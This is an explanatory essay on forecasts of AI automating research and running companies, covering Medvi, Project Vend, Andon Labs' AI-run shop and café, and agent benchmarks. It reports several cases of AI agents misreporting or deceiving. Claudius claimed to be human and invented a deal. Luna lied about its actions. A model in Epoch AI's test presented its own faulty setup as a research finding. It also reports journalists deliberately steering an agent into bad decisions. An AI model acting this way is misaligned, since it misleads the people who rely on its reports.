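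His figures imply that matching a team whose members all work s times as fast takes about s² times as many people, because large teams divide work inefficiently. A sevenfold speedup would therefore be worth 49 times as many people, so 2% of the researchers with AI would equal the whole staff without it. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 40% of their headcount to use the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Keeping 60% of the staff corresponds to a speedup of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3. This comparison understates the total benefit of AI, because the alternative was an older model rather than none. But GPT-5.2 dates from late 2025, so the comparison covers the period in which Anthropic's acceleration took place. If Anthropic's researchers would give similar answers, AI explains only a small part of that acceleration.

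Tadepalli's other main objection concerns the step from a SAR to a TED-AI. METR studied research on AI, where code and benchmarks provide quick feedback. Its assessment doesn't address the view that AI will struggle to become an expert lawyer or manager because companies have too little data on such work. The authors' forecast of a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI therefore depends on a part of their model that the new evidence didn't test.

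ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how sensitive that part is. His variant of the November model divides research taste into two skills. One is finding small experiments whose gains carry over to large models, and the other is judging whether the measured gains have any real value. Companies can train AI for the first because the results come back as scores. The second is hard to measure. If both skills improve at the same fast rate, the variant gives a TED-AI in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, the date is February 2029. Nobody has measured the slower rate, so 2029 is no better established than 2027, but one unmeasured number moves the forecast by 20 months.

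### Whether the revisions were reasonable

A forecaster who learns something new should change her forecast, and the authors deserve credit for publishing each change with its reasons. But frequent changes can also mean that a model has little connection to the events it is meant to predict. Probability theory offers a rough way to distinguish these cases. If a forecaster uses all her evidence well, the squared changes in her probability, including the final change to 0 or 1, add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is her first probability.

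Suppose someone's probability that AI will automate coding by the end of 2027 went from 40% to 20%, then to 40%, 55% and 75%. These numbers are invented, but Kokotajlo's medians moved in much the same way. The expected sum of the squared changes, including the final move to 100% or 0%, is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The changes so far add up to 0.14. If AI does automate coding by the deadline, the move to 100% adds 0.06 and brings the total to 0.21, close to the expected sum. If it doesn't, the move to 0% adds 0.56 and the total is 0.71, about three times the expected sum. Whether the same revisions look sensible or erratic therefore depends on the outcome.

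Good forecasters can't predict which way they will revise next, because they would already have made any revision they expected. Yet Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he had private information pointing to earlier dates, planned to reconsider within three months and expected to move earlier. He and Lifland then moved earlier three times in a row. Three revisions would all go the same way one time in four by chance, so this doesn't prove a habit, but it is consistent with their reacting too slowly to the evidence during 2026.

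The reasons for the revisions count against the model more than the number of revisions does. Nearly all of the five-year shift in 2025 came from correcting the model, while the world changed very little. Part of the April revision came from a new opinion about what time horizon an Automated Coder needs. The November revision followed a result the model had assigned a probability of less than 4%. Each time, the model mainly converted the authors' judgement about the inputs into a date.

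The broader picture has held up better. All of Kokotajlo's earlier medians fall within the range he gave in August, so he had not overstated his precision. Comparing events directly with the scenario also gave steadier dates than the model did. In April 2026 that method put full automation of coding in 2028, and in August it put it in mid-2027, while the model's date for the same kind of event moved by five years within 2025.

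The November forecast's deadline is only a year away, but scoring it may be difficult. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if the leading companies agree to pause in 2027 and no SAR appears, nobody will be able to say it was wrong. The definition of a SAR also refers to a choice between human researchers and AI that no company is likely to face. OpenAI's survey question comes close to measuring that choice. If the companies asked it every few months, with no AI at all as the alternative, outsiders could see whether the share of headcount that researchers would give up was approaching 100%.

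## Forecasts of companies run by AI

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be able to run a company. Others have forecast when such companies will appear, and most of their predictions concern the weak form of the organisation milestone, a firm with one employee and many AI agents. Such a firm falls well short of the fifth level on OpenAI's scale.

### The one-person company worth a billion dollars

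Sam Altman made the best-known forecast in early 2024, in an interview with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit. Confino (2024) reports that Altman and other technology executives had a betting pool on when a founder would first reach a billion-dollar valuation without hiring anyone. In a longer quotation given by the newsletter writer Evan Armstrong, Altman expected ten-person companies worth a billion dollars "pretty soon", but said only that the one-person version would happen. Because he gave no deadline for the one-person company, that forecast can't be proven wrong.

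At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that the first billion-dollar company with one human employee would appear in 2026. According to Eastern Eye, he said at a later conference that it could still appear before the end of that year. Neither he nor Altman said who would have to value the company or whether contractors would count as employees.

Both questions matter for the leading candidate, Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online. The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother)* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes how Matthew Gallagher started it from his house in 2024 with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, which he used to write the software, produce the advertisements and answer customers. Medvi had sales of $401 million and a net profit of $65 million in 2025, and in April 2026 it was on course for sales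 of $1.8 billion that year. The New York Times checked the revenue and profit against the company's accounts. Altman told the newspaper that he appeared to have won the bet.

On a strict reading, Gallagher had not. He had hired his brother, had two engineers on contract, and paid a law firm, an accounting firm and several media agencies. Two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, provided the doctors, pharmacies and shipping. They also took over customer calls after Medvi's chatbot had passed more than 1,000 of them to Gallagher's phone. A competitor, Hims & Hers, had sales of about $1 million per employee in 2025. Medvi's sales were about $200 million per employee, counting both brothers, but much of the difference arises because other companies employ the people who do Medvi's work.

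Medvi also has no official valuation, since it has never raised money from investors. A $1 billion valuation would be about 15 times its 2025 profit. That is an ordinary multiple for a fast-growing company, but the way Medvi grew might put buyers off. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* criticises the company for still running advertisements with fake doctors and patients, apparently made with AI, after it had supposedly fixed the problem. Marcus argues in *The back story behind the first “$1.8 Billion” dollar “AI Company* that AI was not the only reason for Medvi's success.

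Marginal Revolution's *Sam Altman’s prediction has come through* (2026) accepts Medvi anyway, arguing that two brothers are close enough to one person. In June, Bilanz's *Solo-Unicorn* (2026) still described a billion-dollar company with one employee as something that might soon exist. In November, International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) was about million-dollar companies, not billion-dollar ones. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, there is no confirmed case of a one-employee company valued at a billion dollars. Amodei's forecast will therefore probably fail on a strict reading, though a lenient judge could already count it as correct.

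Dated forecasts of companies with no staff are much rarer. The closest is the AI Futures Project's forecast of a TED-AI, but it concerns what AI could do rather than what companies will do. The same is true of Simon's claim that machines would be able to do any human work. A forecast about companies with no staff would need careful wording, because many investment funds already hold billions of dollars and employ nobody, since a separate management company does all the work.

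### How unusual such a company would be

Companies with few employees reached huge valuations before today's AI. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, or about $77 million per employee. WhatsApp had about 55 when Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion in 2014, or about $345 million per employee. A one-person company worth $1 billion would have about three times WhatsApp's value per employee, so the forecast is bold but doesn't go far beyond what has already happened.

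Laplace's rule gives a rough base rate. Suppose that 1,200 start-ups have reached a valuation of $1 billion, none of them with only one employee, and that another 150 do so each year. These round numbers are about the right size. The chance that at least one of the next 150 has only one employee is then 150/(1,200 + 150 + 1), or 11%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 to 1 would raise that to an even chance. Under Davidson's prior, it would take far stronger evidence to reach an even chance of AI that replaces a research staff.

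According to figures from the payment company Stripe, reported by Sina Finance, the number of one-person businesses on its platform with annual revenue above $1 million doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number above $10 million almost tripled. But a business with $10 million in revenue would be worth only $100 million, even at a generous valuation of ten times revenue. Such businesses are also rare. The 29.8 million Americans who work for themselves produce an average of about $57,000 each.

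Valuations may be a bigger obstacle than revenue. A start-up usually gets an official valuation by selling shares to investors, and then spends much of the money on hiring. A founder who needs no staff, like Gallagher, may not need investors either, and so may never get an official valuation. But investors now value start-ups highly early on. Nolan (2026), in *AI is supercharging the timeline from founding to unicorn status*, reports that one in five European start-ups reaches a $1 billion valuation within two years, which must mean one in five of those that ever reach it.

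In the United States, about a fifth of new firms close within a year and about half within five years. So if a forecaster gives a 20% chance that someone will start a company with no human staff by 2030, and thinks AI would run it as well as people run new firms, she should give only about a 10% chance that such a company will start by then and last five years.

### Project Vend

The longest-running public experiment with an AI manager began in March 2025 with a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run the business under the name Claudius. According to the instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the model owned the machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and exchange messages with customers.

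Claudius lost money. The Decoder reports that its net worth fell after it bought a large number of metal cubes, then recovered briefly before dropping sharply. Claudius sometimes noticed inefficient prices but never corrected them for long. On 31 March it imagined a deal with Sarah, a non-existent employee of Andon Labs. It also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes* reports that Anthropic still concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because an AI would only have to compete with human performance at a lower cost.

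Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and a record of what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and Claudius opened vending machines in New York and London. One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request.

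Adding an AI chief executive, which Anthropic named Seymour Cash, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. Its arithmetic was also unreliable. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the shortfall as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. On some nights Cash and Claudius had long conversations about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of Cash, which shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

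Staff could still talk the agents into bad decisions:

- Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee told them that an American law of 1958 forbids such contracts.
- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to act as a guard, which is below California's minimum wage.
- An employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a name for the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected to the job.

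The system did worse when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists try it. According to an account quoted by Retail Systems, the business offered everything for free, ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish, and went bankrupt. The journalists were trying to break it, as Anthropic wanted. Most customers wouldn't try so hard, but a real business has to survive the few who do.

Throughout the project, people stocked the shelves, delivered the goods and helped the agents out of awkward situations. Claudius also could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve every purchase.

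### AI managers with human staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

Luna, the AI running a store in San Francisco, could recruit staff but was less good at choosing stock. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with empty front windows, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that Luna lied about what it had done and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

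Managing staff also exposed a weakness that running a vending machine could not. Luna dismissed a worker only after they had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) explains that Luna took so long because the staff handbook had dropped out of the model's working memory. Human managers also put off dismissals, but they rarely forget that company rules exist.

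Andon Labs has since opened a café that is also run by AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by telephone and made the job offers without human help, while other agents handled supplies and customers. A year earlier Claudius had struggled to set the price of a snack, so the range of work that an AI manager can attempt has grown quickly. But Andon Labs pays the rent and provided the starting money, so staying open for a few months is weak evidence that an AI manager can do this work well enough to keep a business going.

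### Simulated businesses, office work and freelance projects

Simulations let researchers repeat such experiments many times. Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in February 2025, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine. In the first results, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried. But every model had runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered. By February 2026, in a second version of the test, Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing a simulated year with about $8,000. Simulated customers and suppliers are easier to deal with than Anthropic's staff, as the losses in the first phase of Project Vend showed.

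TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests AI agents on office work such as programming, preparing budgets and asking colleagues for information. The best agent completed 24% of the 175 tasks in December 2024 and 30% a few months later.

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The best agent in the first results, from October 2025, was Manus. It did acceptable work on six projects (2.5%) and earned $1,720. Scale AI, which helped create the index, found that 45.6% of the failed submissions were below the standard a client would accept and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. People were still quoting the 2.5% figure in November 2026, but it describes models from 2025.

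Newer models do better but are still far from reliable. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives pass rates of 22.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5 on Agents' Last Exam, another test of AI agents. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that agents rarely met professional standards on a new Scale AI benchmark in June.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

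Epoch AI tested AI on its staff's tasks and graded the results by hand to the standard it expects of employees. It said ordinary benchmarks miss the messier parts of real work because they need tasks a computer can grade quickly. Epoch AI had first tried this approach in February 2026, when the researcher Anson Ho attempted to automate his own job. AI failed all of his tasks, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

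*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test from October. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A human reviewer would have to notice this, and checking for such errors takes much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

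Epoch AI repeated the test in November with six models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

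A model can meet most of the requirements and still fail every task. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it has a 14% chance (0.82^10) of meeting all ten. At 65%, the chance is 1.3%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why a rise from 65% to 82% could be important progress even if the model still completes no tasks.

The headline result also understates how much of Epoch AI's work AI can do. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI partly automated that step and dropped it from the test. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will always fail the tasks that remain, however much of the organisation's work they take over.

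OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes its model more favourably, advertising "professional outputs that match industry standards". Both assessments could be right, because a research institute's standards are probably stricter than those of most industries. The management scholar Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but his *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) defines AGI by intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, and notes that this excludes most actual jobs.

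### From finished tasks to a working organisation

Even an AI that passed most of these tests might not be able to run a company, because a company makes thousands of decisions that depend on one another. Suppose an AI manager makes 20 decisions a day, and each has a 0.1% chance of containing a serious error, meaning one that a person would have to correct. Its chance of making no serious errors in a day is 0.999^20, or about 98%, so it would do very well in a day-long test. Over a year, it makes 7,300 decisions, and that chance falls to 0.999^7,300, or about 0.07%.

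Organisations deal with this by having someone check the work. The result depends on how many of the errors the checker catches:

| Share of errors caught | Serious errors a year | Chance of a year without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 0.07% |
| 50% | 3.65 | 2.6% |
| 95% | 0.37 | 69% |
| 99% | 0.07 | 93% |

A second AI agent assigned to check the first one's work may miss the same errors. Cash and Claudius both missed the problem with the onion contract. In Epoch AI's November test, models also preferred their own output to better human work, a bias that would make them worse reviewers. Agents built on different models might catch more errors.

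The example is pessimistic in one respect, since human managers also make serious errors and their companies usually survive. But it is optimistic in assuming that errors are independent. An agent that believes in a supplier who doesn't exist will base other decisions on that belief.

Organisations also have to decide what is worth doing, while in most tests the AI is given its task. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, tested three models on 322 real jobs. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* points out that Upwork used only fixed-price jobs with a clearly defined scope and left out open-ended work. Luna had the goal of making a profit, but that goal did not specify how many candles a shop needs. Anthropic suspects that training the models in Project Vend to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice instead of a business that has to make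 money.

Somebody must also be legally responsible for a company run by AI. Andon Market calls itself San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique and names Luna as its owner. But Andon Labs employs the staff, because an AI can't be a party to an employment contract, and an injured customer would sue Andon Labs. When Medvi's chatbot invented prices, Gallagher honoured them at his own expense. The need for legal responsibility makes a company with no people much harder to create than a company with one person. But taking that responsibility may not require much work, and one person could do it for many AI-run shops.

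### How quickly firms reorganise

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. Companies first have to turn new methods into products, and then people have to change their habits, workplaces and rules, which has historically taken decades.

Electricity is the standard example of how long companies can take to reorganise around a new technology. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half of the power in American factories until about 1920. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the belts and shafts that carried its power to the machines. The biggest gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the factory around the flow of work. Computers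 took less time. They spread through American offices in the 1980s, and productivity growth picked up in about 1995.

OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined $100 billion a year in revenue less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. This shows that customers buy AI quickly, but it doesn't contradict the argument, because they can buy AI without reorganising. A company that gives AI to its existing staff may pay as much for it as one that rebuilds itself around AI, just as a factory with a single large motor still paid for its electricity.

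Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), gives a better view of reorganisation. It reports that by August agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the staff who directed them. But in sessions where a person and an agent worked together, the agent spent 80% of the time waiting for the person to answer. Without the waiting, it could do up to five times as much in the same session, though the person may need that time to check its work. Anthropic still resembles a factory that switched from steam to electricity but kept its belts and shafts, because its agents have to work at the pace of the people who direct them.

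The study also includes evidence that change can be fast. Over roughly the same period, the share of junior staff among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. A company that builds AI is likely to adapt to it faster than a bank or a hospital, so this is probably close to the fastest pace possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for such established organisations. A founder who starts alone has no staff to retrain and no old procedures to replace, which is probably one reason one-person companies have grown so quickly. The argument is also weaker against the first company without people than against such companies becoming common. The first would require one determined founder, suitable AI and a workable legal arrangement. For such companies to be common by 2030, firms would have to reorganise within eight years of ChatGPT's release. Office computers took roughly 15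 years to have a visible effect on productivity, even though firms kept their staff.
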